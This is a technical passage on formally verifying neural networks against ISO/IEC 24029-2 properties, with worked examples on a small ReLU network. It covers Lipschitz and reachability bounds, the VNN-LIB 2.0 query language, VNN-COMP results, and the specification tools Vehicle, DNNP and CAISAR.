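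Because the Lipschitz constant is 2, the output can move by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 within a radius of 0.1, which proves the sensitivity limit of 0.3. The output at the sample is 0.3 above the boundary of class A, so the network is stable at every radius below 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. On this network the Lipschitz constant gives the exact output range, but on others it may give a wider one. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that the tightest interval around a function's output is never wider than the one the Lipschitz constant implies.

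*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extended this result to every ℓp norm, and reports that for networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

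An alternative that takes less computation is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. On the small network, each layer can double an L∞ change, so the product is 4. This bound is valid, but it allows an output change of up to 0.4 within *D*, too large to prove either the sensitivity limit or stability. It guarantees stability only below a radius of 0.075, half the true value.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks that come with such bounds by design, distinguishes verification, which checks a specified radius, from certification, which can return any radius at which the network is robust. Both 0.075 and 0.14 are correct certificates for the sample, so a small certificate may reflect a fragile network or just a loose bound.

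An *L* below the true constant is a worse error than one above it, because it makes a network look steadier than it is. Zhou and colleagues divide methods for estimating the constant into scalable ones without validated results and validated ones that do not scale. CLEVER, a popular statistical method in the scalable group, can significantly underestimate the constant. An assessor who receives a Lipschitz figure should first ask whether it is a proved upper bound or an estimate.

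Names can mislead here too. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a property with a parameter called "Lipschitz" effectively sets a fixed limit on the change in output within a ball. The rate formula is stricter because it also limits how much the output can change when the input changes very slightly. A rate limit *L* within radius ε implies an output limit of *L*ε, but not the reverse. None of the eight networks that Casadio and colleagues trained met their rate limit around any test image. Every ReLU network meets the formula for some *L*, so the networks probably failed because the team chose a strict *L*.

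### Relevance

To write relevance as a formula, a developer needs a number *I*ᵢ for the impact of each input. The required order might then be *I*₁ > *I*₂ > *I*₃. ISO/IEC do not define "impact", so the developer has to choose how to measure it.

An obvious candidate is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is below 1, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the two inputs matter equally. Where the sum is above 1, the slopes are 2 and 0, so only *x*₁ matters. The sample (0.8, 0.2) lies on the line between the two regions, where the slopes are undefined. A requirement that *x*₁ matter at least as much as *x*₂ holds wherever the slopes exist in *D*, but a requirement that *x*₁ matter more fails on half of *D*.

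Changing one input at a time gives a clearer answer. With *x*₂ fixed at 0.2, moving *x*₁ across its range takes *y* from 0.5 to 0.8, a spread of 0.3. With *x*₁ fixed at 0.8, *y* stays between 0.6 and 0.7 as *x*₂ moves, a spread of 0.1, so *x*₁ ranks first by this measure.

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) was an early attempt to base rankings on a verifier's bounds instead of sampled outputs. Such a ranking depends on how tight the bounds are. Plain intervals put *y* between 0.5 and 0.8 in both of the cases above, so the two cases tie even though their true spreads differ by a factor of three.

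#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, also accounts for how inputs act together. The calculation starts with every input at a baseline value and switches them to their actual values one by one. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input switches, averaged over all possible orders of switching.

With (0.7, 0.3) as the baseline, *y* starts at 0.4. Switching *x*₁ to 0.8 adds 0.2 if done first and 0.1 if done second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. Switching *x*₂ to 0.2 adds 0.1 if done first and nothing if done second, so its value is 0.05. But with (0.7, 0.1) as the baseline, the values are 0.1 and −0.1, which are equal in magnitude. Both baselines are corners of *D*. Developers often average over a set of background samples, which makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary, but they still have to choose the samples.

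Boetius and colleagues built the first method that uses neural network verification to compute proved lower and upper bounds on Shapley values. It groups the possible combinations of switched inputs, bounds the output for each group, and splits the groups until the bounds are tight enough. If the lower bound for one input is above the upper bound for another, the first input is certain to have the larger Shapley value, even if neither exact value is known.

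Exact Shapley values are thought to be harder to compute than NP-hard problems. Within its ten-minute limit, the method found them for networks with up to 25 inputs, and it found useful bounds for one network with 60 inputs. It failed to find tight bounds on three other data sets with fewer than 60 inputs. For a handwritten digit, the team grouped the pixels into 64 blocks and obtained exact values in 34 seconds. This is progress, but each result explains a single prediction, whereas a relevance criterion in ISO/IEC's sense covers a domain.

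#### Sufficient sets of inputs

Verifiers are better suited to a related question: which inputs are enough to guarantee the class? Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use this definition, in which *S* is a set of inputs:

*S* is an explanation if every *x*′ in *D* with *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S* has the required class

An explanation is minimal if dropping any input from it breaks the guarantee. One of ISO/IEC's examples is checking whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. A developer can do this by fixing the wheel pixels, letting all other pixels vary, and using the verifier to check whether the label stays the same. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that checking whether one set of inputs guarantees the label takes a single verification query, while proving that the set is minimal takes many.

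However, a sufficient set does not rank the inputs, and it changes with the radius. On the small network, *S* can be empty at any radius below 0.15, because the class stays the same even when both inputs vary. From 0.15 to just below 0.3, fixing either input is enough, so there are two minimal explanations with no input in common. From 0.3 upwards, only fixing *x*₁ is enough. At a radius of 0.2, a developer who tested the inputs separately would find that each can vary without changing the class and might conclude that neither matters. But if both vary, (0.6, 0.4) gives *y* = 0.2 and class B. Boumazouza and colleagues warn of this mistake.

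Explanations of this kind now exist for networks of moderate size. Boumazouza and colleagues tested a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, letting pixels vary by up to 0.05. Their method found minimal explanations that averaged 114 of the 784 pixels and took 34 seconds. VeriX+, the leading earlier method, averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. The new method did worse on one traffic-sign network, averaging 333 inputs to VeriX+'s 313. The team also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design, on small colour photographs.

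The size of an explanation depends partly on the verifier. When Elsaleh and colleagues extracted explanations, they counted every timeout as a failure to free the inputs being tested. This keeps the guarantee sound, but a pixel can be in the explanation either because the label depends on it or because the verifier ran out of time.

All of these methods explain one prediction at a time. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives a guaranteed limit on how much a smoothed map of the inputs' importance can change when the image changes slightly. This extends the result from a single image to a small ball of images around it, which is still far from showing that a network relies on the wheels in every picture of a car.

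### Reachability

For the environment model, suppose *p* is a vehicle's distance from a wall, the network's inputs are *p* and a constant 0.2, and at each step the vehicle moves towards the wall by half the network's output:

*p*′ = *p* − 0.5·*y*(*p*, 0.2)

The vehicle starts with *p* between 0.7 and 0.9, and the unsafe set *U* contains every *p* of 0.2 or less. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which computes the set of all possible next states from the set of current states and repeats. Researchers have applied the same idea to aircraft that avoid collisions. If *R*₀ is the set of initial states and *K* is the number of steps, the formulas are:

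*R*ₖ₊₁ = the set of all *p*′ that follow from some *p* in *R*ₖ

avoid: *R*ₖ contains no state in *U*, for *k* = 0, 1, …, *K*

reach: every state in *R*<sub>*K*</sub> is in the goal set *G*

For *p* up to 0.8, the network returns *p* − 0.2, so the next distance is 0.5*p* + 0.1. For *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, it returns 2*p* − 1, so the next distance is 0.5. The exact set of distances therefore runs from 0.45 to 0.5 after one step and from 0.325 to 0.35 after two, so both sets stay above 0.2.

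Interval arithmetic gives a much worse result. In the first step it puts *y* between 0.5 and 0.8, then subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance and the smallest movement from the largest distance, which gives a set from 0.3 to 0.65. In the second step the set runs from 0.075 to 0.6 and overlaps the unsafe set, so the verifier proves nothing. It has not found a collision either, because no vehicle in the model can reach 0.075. That would require a vehicle near the wall to make the large movement that the network commands only when the vehicle is far away.

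Jafarpour and colleagues describe this approach as treating the controller like an adversary. Their own method uses linear bounds from existing verifiers to track how the network's output depends on the state. They tested it on a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. Sets that are too large are still useful if they avoid *U* or fit inside *G*. If they only partly overlap the goal, they cannot show that reaching it is possible, because vehicles may be unable to enter the overlapping part.

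ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not specify a number of steps. In the example, the property holds for any number of steps, but computing sets one by one cannot prove this. The proof also needs the fact that, for *p* between 0.2 and 0.8, the gap between *p* and 0.2 halves at every step, so the vehicle approaches 0.2 without reaching it.

The result changes if the environment model includes a disturbance that can push the vehicle up to 0.01 closer to the wall at each step. The vehicle then stays above 0.2 for four steps, but if it starts at 0.7, it can be at 0.19625 after five. A developer who chose to check four steps could therefore correctly prove that the vehicle is safe for those steps, even though it can enter the unsafe set on the fifth.

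### Formulas, tools and open choices

The table sets out what a developer has to decide for each property, in addition to the domain *D* itself.

| Property | Formula | Type of tool | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | For all *x* in *D*, the class is *c*, or ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ δ | Interval or linear bounds, with splitting where needed | True label or current output as reference; tolerance; treatment of class boundaries |
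| Stability, open-ended | Greatest lower bound of the radii at which a violation exists | Repeated verifier queries; Lipschitz bounds for a safe but possibly smaller radius | Distance; shape and centre of the region; precision |
| Sensitivity | ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *t*, ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *t*, or ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ | Linear bounds with splitting; proved Lipschitz bounds | Change from the sample, total spread or rate; threshold; distance |
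| Relevance | *I*₁ > *I*₂ > …, or the inputs in *S* guarantee the class | Proved bounds on Shapley values; verifier queries with some inputs fixed | Measure of impact; baseline; radius; treatment of ties; one prediction or many |
| Reachability | *R*ₖ contains no unsafe state for *k* = 0, …, *K*, or *R*<sub>*K*</sub> lies within the goal set | Step-by-step computation of sets, combined with bounds on the network | Environment model; disturbances; number of steps; whether a goal can be reached or always will be |

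## Writing a property for a verifier: VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Most verifiers read the property and the network from separate files. The network file is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format that lets a developer train a network in one framework and run it in another. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph in which each node applies an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, to arrays of numbers called tensors.

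The property file is written in VNN-LIB, a language that borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. An SMT-LIB file contains a whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB file only sets conditions on a network in a separate file. Roy and colleagues explain that this separation is meant to let developers verify the same network file they deploy.

### A query describes a counterexample

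A VNN-LIB file, or query, lists the conditions that a counterexample to the property must meet. The verifier searches for an input that meets them all. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" (sat) and the property is false. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable" (unsat) and the property is proved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include this convention in the competition's rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

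For the small network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), a counterexample to stability is an input in the box *D* with *y* at or below 0.3. In version 2.0 of the language, the query is:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real [1]))
(assert (>= x[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= x[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= x[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= x[1] 0.3))
(assert (<= y[0] 0.3))
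```

The first line gives the language version. The next three lines declare a network *f* with an input tensor of size two and an output tensor of size one, where `real` is the number type and the square brackets give the size. In each assertion, the operator comes before the values it compares, and positions in a tensor count from zero, so `(>= x[0] 0.7)` means *x*₁ ≥ 0.7. The four assertions about `x` confine the input to the box, and the last line describes the failure. Since *y* is never below 0.4 in this box, the answer is unsat.

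At a radius of 0.15 the answer changes to sat, because one corner of the box gives exactly 0.3. If the developer had written `<` instead of `<=` in the last line, the verifier would correctly answer unsat at this radius too, and the proof would miss a real failure.

Other mistakes are easier to catch. If a developer writes the property itself, `(> y[0] 0.3)`, instead of its opposite, the verifier will return an ordinary input as a "counterexample". Swapping the bounds 0.7 and 0.9 is worse, because no number is both above 0.9 and below 0.7, so the query is unsat for every network. An assessor can catch this by deleting the output condition and checking that the rest of the query is satisfiable.

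A classifier with ten scores fails if any of the nine other classes scores at least as high as the correct one, so the output condition is nine comparisons joined by `or`. A 32-by-32 colour photograph also needs 6,144 input limits, so developers generate these files with a program.

Failures close to a boundary also cause problems in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the query's conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points,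 but its answer does not count against tools that proved the property.

Contradictory answers are therefore still possible. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control properties, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 34, while the tools in second and third place, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, each of these two tools refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved, yet no tool received a penalty. The tolerance rule probably explains this.

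### The faults of version 1.0

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues find four faults in that version.

Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted incompatible variants. Even the names of tensor elements were unsettled. Demarchi and colleagues allow an element to be named by its row and column or by a single number that counts through the tensor row by row, but their formula for that number counts column by column. In an image with two rows and three columns, the pixel in row 0 and column 1 is number 1 by their description but number 2 by their formula, so a tool built from the formula would constrain the wrong pixel.

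**One network with one input and one output.** A query could not compare two networks, or two runs of the same network.

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no number types, so a developer could not specify whether the verifier should reason about real numbers or floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic in which networks normally run.

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no semantics defining which mathematical problem a query stands for. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, and they treat the output condition as this safe range. Under the competition's convention, the output condition describes a failure, so a verifier would find an acceptable acceleration and answer sat.

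These faults also make it hard to tell what version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic, whereas Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Version 1.0 has no grammar, so the disagreement cannot be settled authoritatively.

### Workarounds in the benchmarks

Developers got around the limits of version 1.0 by changing the networks. In the power-grid benchmark, for example, one physical constraint is that the power arriving at each point of the grid must balance the power leaving it. Calculating how far a prediction violates such constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the benchmark's developers built the calculation into the network. The verified file contains the predictor followed by layers that compute the violations, and the query only limits the size of the network's outputs.

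Another benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its developers had approximated the network with linear formulas and wanted to prove that its output *y* stays close to them:

*Ax* + *b* + *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *u*

Here *A* and *b* define the linear formula, and *l* and *u* are the margins. The developers could not write the condition on the output in VNN-LIB because it also includes the input *x*. They therefore added a skip connection, which carries the input values past the network's layers to its output, and another layer to compute the linear formula there.

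A third benchmark concerns a database index made of several networks, where the prediction of one determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not handle this switching between networks, so the benchmark's developers trained a single larger network to replace them.

In all three cases, the verified file differs from the deployed file, which defeats the purpose of keeping the query and the network separate. For the taxiing network, an assessor can still remove the added layers and check that the rest is identical to the deployed file. For the power grid, the assessor also has to check that the added layers calculate the physics correctly, because a sign error there could lead to a valid proof about a meaningless number. For the database index, no such check is possible because the replacement computes a different function, so a proof about it does not carry over to the original networks.

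Version 2.0 removes the need for the skip connection, because one assertion can combine inputs and outputs. It still supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, not sines or cosines. However, a developer could now put the physics in a second network and require that network's inputs to equal the predictor's outputs, leaving the deployed file unchanged. In 2026 both benchmarks still used the modified networks.

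### Network theories and the meaning of ONNX

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025. His announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), describes its formal grammar and formal semantics. The semantics was difficult to write because a query's meaning depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics, only informal definitions that keep changing.

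Roy and colleagues address this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything a model format must supply before a query has a meaning. The list includes the format's number types, a way to refer to a node's output, and the mathematical function each model computes. They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list. Filling it in for a particular version of ONNX completes the definition, and when ONNX changes, only the entries need updating. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a theorem prover, which helps rule out inconsistencies in the language but does not show that any verifier follows it.

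The approach is sound, but the most important entry, the function that each model computes, has no official definition until ONNX has a formal semantics. In principle, two verifiers could interpret an ONNX operation differently and both be said to conform to VNN-LIB 2.0. The ONNX Safety-Related Profile, a working group formed in 2024, is developing a semantics for a subset of ONNX but had not announced a release date as of 2026.

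A query in version 2.0 also does not identify the network it is about. The name `f` in the example is only a label, which the user pairs with an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The query therefore still works when someone exports the model again under different names, but it can also be paired with any other network of the right shape. An assessor needs the model file, the command that paired it with the query, and the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues note that current records sometimes omit these versions.

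The verifier matches declared inputs to the model's inputs by order. If a network takes two images of the same size and a new export swaps their order, the type checker will not detect the swap.

### Two copies, two versions and hidden nodes

Many properties compare two runs of one network. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within some distance of each other produce similar outputs. Monotonicity requires that raising an input never lowers the output. In version 1.0, developers had to merge two copies into a single ONNX file. In version 2.0, a developer declares the network twice and marks the second declaration `equal-to` the first. The small network's total spread makes a simple example:

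```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input u real [2])
  (declare-output v real [1]))
(assert (> (- y[0] v[0]) 0.3))
```

With the box limits added for both `x` and `u`, this query describes two inputs in the box whose outputs differ by more than 0.3. The answer is sat, because (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.8 and (0.7, 0.3) gives 0.4. The language has no absolute value, but none is necessary here because the two copies can be swapped. The `equal-to` line requires both names to refer to the same model file, and it lets the verifier reuse results from one copy for the other.

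The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. It also suits quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely so that the network can run on cheaper hardware. A developer can use the keyword to check that the two versions agree within a tolerance on every input in a domain.

Version 2.0 allows isomorphic networks to have different number types, but it does not allow comparisons between values of different types. If the original network returns 32-bit floating-point numbers and the quantised version returns 8-bit integers, no assertion can compare their outputs directly. Declaring everything as `real` makes the comparison possible, but the verifier may then ignore some of the rounding that the developer wanted to check.

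Version 2.0 also gives access to hidden nodes, the intermediate results inside the network. Roy and colleagues suggest using this to reason about the internal encoding that one part of a network passes to another. The declaration must name the intermediate tensor as it appears in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the model can break such a query.

### The type "real"

A developer who declares a tensor as `float32` wants an answer about the 32-bit numbers the network computes when it runs. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function of real numbers and ignore floating-point rounding. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting proof may not hold for the running network. They included the type because so many verifiers already ignore rounding, and they thought it better to have the developer's explicit permission than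 to declare all these tools non-compliant.

An assessor who sees `real` in a query can tell that the proof is about an idealised network and that someone still has to account for rounding. The absence of `real` is less informative, because the type records what the developer wanted, not what the verifier did. For example, PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say the same for graphics processors, which it can use to handle large networks.

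### Which of the four ISO/IEC properties fit

Stability over a fixed domain suits VNN-LIB best. Each domain needs one query, so proving stability around 1,000 test images takes 1,000 queries. Specifying an L2 ball requires multiplying variables, which the language allows but a verifier need not support. Finding the largest stable radius always takes several queries, because a query cannot express maximization.

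Sensitivity also fits well. A limit on the change from a sample takes one copy of the network, and a limit on the total spread takes two. Two copies are also enough for a Lipschitz bound. On the small network, a violation of the bound *L* = 2 in the L∞ distance is a pair of input points for which *y* − *v* is greater than both 2(*x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) and 2(*u*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) in each of the two coordinates. Expressing this takes four assertions.

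Relevance is hard to express in a single query. To show that *x*₁ has more impact than *x*₂, a developer would have to state that some change in *x*₁ changes the output more than every change in *x*₂, but a query can only state that something exists. Two queries can show it using a threshold, here 0.2. The first states that there are two inputs that differ only in *x*₁, with *x*₂ fixed at 0.2, and whose outputs differ by more than the threshold. The answer is sat, since the spread is 0.3. The second states the same for inputs that differ only in *x*₂, with *x*₁ fixed at 0.8. The answer is unsat, since the spread is 0.1. Together, these answers prove that *x*₁ has more impact, so sat is the answer the developer wants from the first query.

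Other measures of impact are harder to express. The language cannot express slopes, although Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add them. A Shapley value compares the output for every combination of switched inputs, so writing one out in full for 20 inputs would take more than a million copies of the network.

Reachability requires unrolling in time, with one copy of the network for each step and assertions that link them. If `p` and `q` are the vehicle's distances from the wall at consecutive steps, the link is:

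```
(assert (== q[0] (- p[0] (* 0.5 y[0]))))
```

Replacing the equation with two inequalities can represent a disturbance of up to 0.01. With five copies, a verifier can then find a route that takes the vehicle into the unsafe set on the fifth step. The environment model has to be simple enough to write with addition and multiplication, or the developer has to supply it as another network.

A query about a single step is sometimes enough to prove a property over an unlimited number of steps, which no query can cover directly. In the model without the disturbance, if the distance is above 0.2 and at most 0.9, the next distance is also in that range. A query with one copy of the network can prove this, and since the vehicle starts in that range, it never leaves it. The argument from one step to all steps is outside the file, so an assessor has to check it separately. The competition benchmark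 cersyve tests conditions of this kind, with the environment model built into the network. VNN-LIB cannot express the probabilities that ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires when the environment is random.

### Adoption

Version 2.0 spread quickly, although few benchmarks require it so far. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and tools used the 1.0 file when they could not handle something in the 2.0 file. Four benchmarks in the second track, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, came only in version 2.0. Six of the thirteen tools solved at least one of these instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all 200.

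| Benchmark available only in version 2.0 | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: refuted | Tools with at least one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 34 | 16 | 5 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Smart Turn, multimodal | 0 | 50 | 2 |

The organisers have not yet published descriptions of these benchmarks, so the results are better evidence about the tools than about the networks. For example, we cannot tell from the 50 refuted monotonicity properties whether anyone should have expected the collision-avoidance networks to be monotonic.

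Tools vary in their support for version 2.0. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle multiple inputs and networks, while SobolBox reads only version 1.0. Agate, a newcomer, reads version 2.0 but could not handle strict inequalities such as `<` when its developer submitted it. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

Free official parsers should make this easier, and Daggitt reports that they run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Version 2.0 also defines a standard command that makes a verifier list the features it supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists, so a developer can search for a tool that handles features such as convolutional layers and polynomial arithmetic.

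VNN-LIB is also used outside the competition. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows how to check VNN-LIB properties of the collision-avoidance networks from within the company's software.

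## Writing a property for people: Vehicle, DNNP and CAISAR

A VNN-LIB query contains very little that an assessor could agree or disagree with. A robustness query for a handwritten digit consists mostly of pixel limits, and unless the author adds comments, the file contains no explanation of which digit they surround or why. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB also has no link to data sets, so the file cannot refer to "the 500 test images".

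Units make the review harder. Developers usually rescale a network's inputs, and sometimes its outputs, to numbers of similar size, a step called normalisation. One ACAS Xu property limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947.691 feet away. With the constants in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 becomes about 3.991. A reviewer needs those constants to compare the 3.991 in a query with the requirement, but the query doesn't contain them.

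Vehicle, DNNP and CAISAR all let a developer write the property in a more readable form and leave the queries to a program.

### An image property in Vehicle

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a specification language and its compiler. The specification below condenses the example in Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

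@network
digits : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Vector Image n

@dataset
labels : Vector Label n

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

near : Image -> Image -> Bool
near x z = forall i j . -epsilon <= x ! i ! j - z ! i ! j <= epsilon

picks : Image -> Label -> Bool
picks x k = forall j . j != k => digits x ! k > digits x ! j

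@property
robust : Vector Bool n
robust = foreach i . forall x .
  valid x and near x (images ! i) => picks x (labels ! i)
```

The developer supplies the network file, the images, the correct labels and ε when running the compiler, which works out the number of images, `n`, from the data. The `!` operator looks up an element, so `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. `near` defines the L∞ ball, and `picks` requires one label to score higher than all the others. The final property requires that, for each image in the data set, every valid image in the ball around it gets the correct label. Because the property uses `foreach`, Vehicle reports a separate answer for each image. If it used `forall`, Vehicle would give one answer for the whole data set, which would be false if even one image were fragile.

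The compiler turns this into queries for Marabou, the only verifier that Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* lists. It writes nine queries for each image, one for each incorrect digit. For 500 images, it turns these 22 lines into 4,500 queries with about seven million limits on pixel values.

The compiler also writes a verification plan, a tree with a query at the end of each branch and an "and" or an "or" at each fork. Vehicle uses this plan to combine Marabou's results into a result for the original property. In this example, an image is robust only if Marabou finds all nine of its queries unsatisfiable. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into the terms of the specification.

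Vehicle can also save a proof cache, which contains the text of the specification, the parameter values, the outcome, and a hash of each network and data file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does). A later command recomputes the hashes and fails if a file has changed. This gives the assessor a record of which network the result is about, which a VNN-LIB query lacks. The manual warns that Vehicle will not detect a change to a network file during verification, which can take days.

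### From a network to a car on a road

Vehicle can also pass a result to a theorem prover, for use in a proof about a larger system. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line, *s* and *r*, and returns a change in sideways velocity, *v*. The car must stay on the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

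The team modelled the car and the wind in Agda and proved that the requirement holds for any network with this property:

if |*s*| ≤ 3.25 and |*r*| ≤ 3.25, then |*v* + 2*s* − *r*| < 1.25

This is enough to keep the car on the road. In the model, the car's next position is *v* + 2*s* − *r*, plus the shift in the wind, plus a correction for the sensor errors. The shift is at most 1, and the correction is at most 0.75 because the current error counts twice and the previous one once. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres too, and the same argument applies at every step.

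The network takes readings between 0 and 1, so the specification includes a function that adds 4 to each reading and divides the result by 8. After compilation, the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If *a* and *b* are the rescaled readings, the two ways to fail become two separate queries that hardly anyone would recognise as statements about a road: *v* + 16*a* − 8*b* ≥ 5.25 and *v* + 16*a* − 8*b* ≤ 2.75.

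Once Marabou has ruled out both failures, Vehicle exports the property to Agda as a theorem whose proof is a reference to the proof cache. Agda accepts the result from Vehicle without checking it, but rejects it if the network file has changed since the verification. The combined argument is therefore only as reliable as Marabou, and it also depends on the model of the car, which Daggitt and colleagues call a toy scenario.

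### The same property in DNNP

DNNV is a framework that runs different verifiers on the same specification, and DNNP is its language, an extension of Python. Robustness around one image looks like this:

```
import numpy as np
N = Network("digits")
x = Image("seven.npy")
eps = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)
Forall(z, Implies(
    (x - eps <= z <= x + eps) & (0 <= z <= 1),
    np.argmax(N(z)) == np.argmax(N(x))))
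```

The reference in the last line is the network's own label for the original image, but a developer could use the true label instead.

Because DNNP is Python, a specification can reuse the code that prepares the network's inputs, but this makes it easy to change units without noticing. *DNNV*, by Shriver, Xu and colleagues, includes an example specification that loads an image, subtracts 0.1307, divides by 0.3081, and then allows each value to change by 2/255. Because the limit applies after the division, it allows a change of only about 0.6 of an 8-bit brightness step, rather than the two steps it would allow on pixel values between 0 and 1. The allowed region therefore contains no other 8-bit image. A proof of this property would be valid, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a guarantee that covers changes of two steps.

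DNNV simplifies the formula and then rewrites the property and the network for the chosen verifier. Of the five verifiers that Shriver and colleagues connected to DNNV, Planet reads one file containing both the network and the property, MIPVerify needs a Julia program, and the other three have the property built into their code. The team tested 12 digit classifiers on 10 images each using 20 specifications, and estimated that they would have needed at least 500 specifications without DNNV.

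MIPVerify also assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1. The balls in this test extended beyond that range, so DNNV's check rejected all 120 properties for MIPVerify. When the team switched off the check, MIPVerify reported at least 33 proofs, but these may cover only the part of each ball within that range. A translator without such a check would have passed these results on as proofs of the full property.

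DNNP supports only properties that hold for all values of a single network input, according to DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP*. It does have a `Forall` quantifier, so Cordeiro and colleagues overstate the limitation when they describe DNNP as lacking quantifiers altogether.

### CAISAR

CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA List, extends WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. A CAISAR specification can load a data set, apply several networks, feed the output of one into another, and do arithmetic on the results. One example requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every input in the unit range, which is useful for checking a compressed network against its original. CAISAR calls the neural network verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum; AIMOS; SAVer, which handles support vector machines; and the general-purpose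 solvers cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo.

Many of these verifiers accept only simple queries, so CAISAR moves a property's more complicated arithmetic into the network as extra operations. This automates the workaround that benchmark developers used for VNN-LIB 1.0 and has the same drawback, which is that the verifier checks an edited network instead of the original.

Alberti and colleagues tested the method on ten ACAS Xu properties, first with normalised numbers and then in the original units, with the normalisation built into the network. PyRAT proved six of the normalised properties but only two in the original units, where it ran out of time on the other eight. The verifier nnenum solved all ten normalised properties. In the original units it solved seven, with the same answers, and crashed on three. Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three true properties in the original units.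 The tools therefore had more difficulty with the original units, which are easier for people to read, but comparing several tools on one specification revealed that one of them was faulty. Vehicle can call only Marabou, so it does not offer that check.

Verifiers also cannot always prove the properties that users can express. Every verifier the team tried on the two-network comparison above timed out.

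### Sentences and boxes

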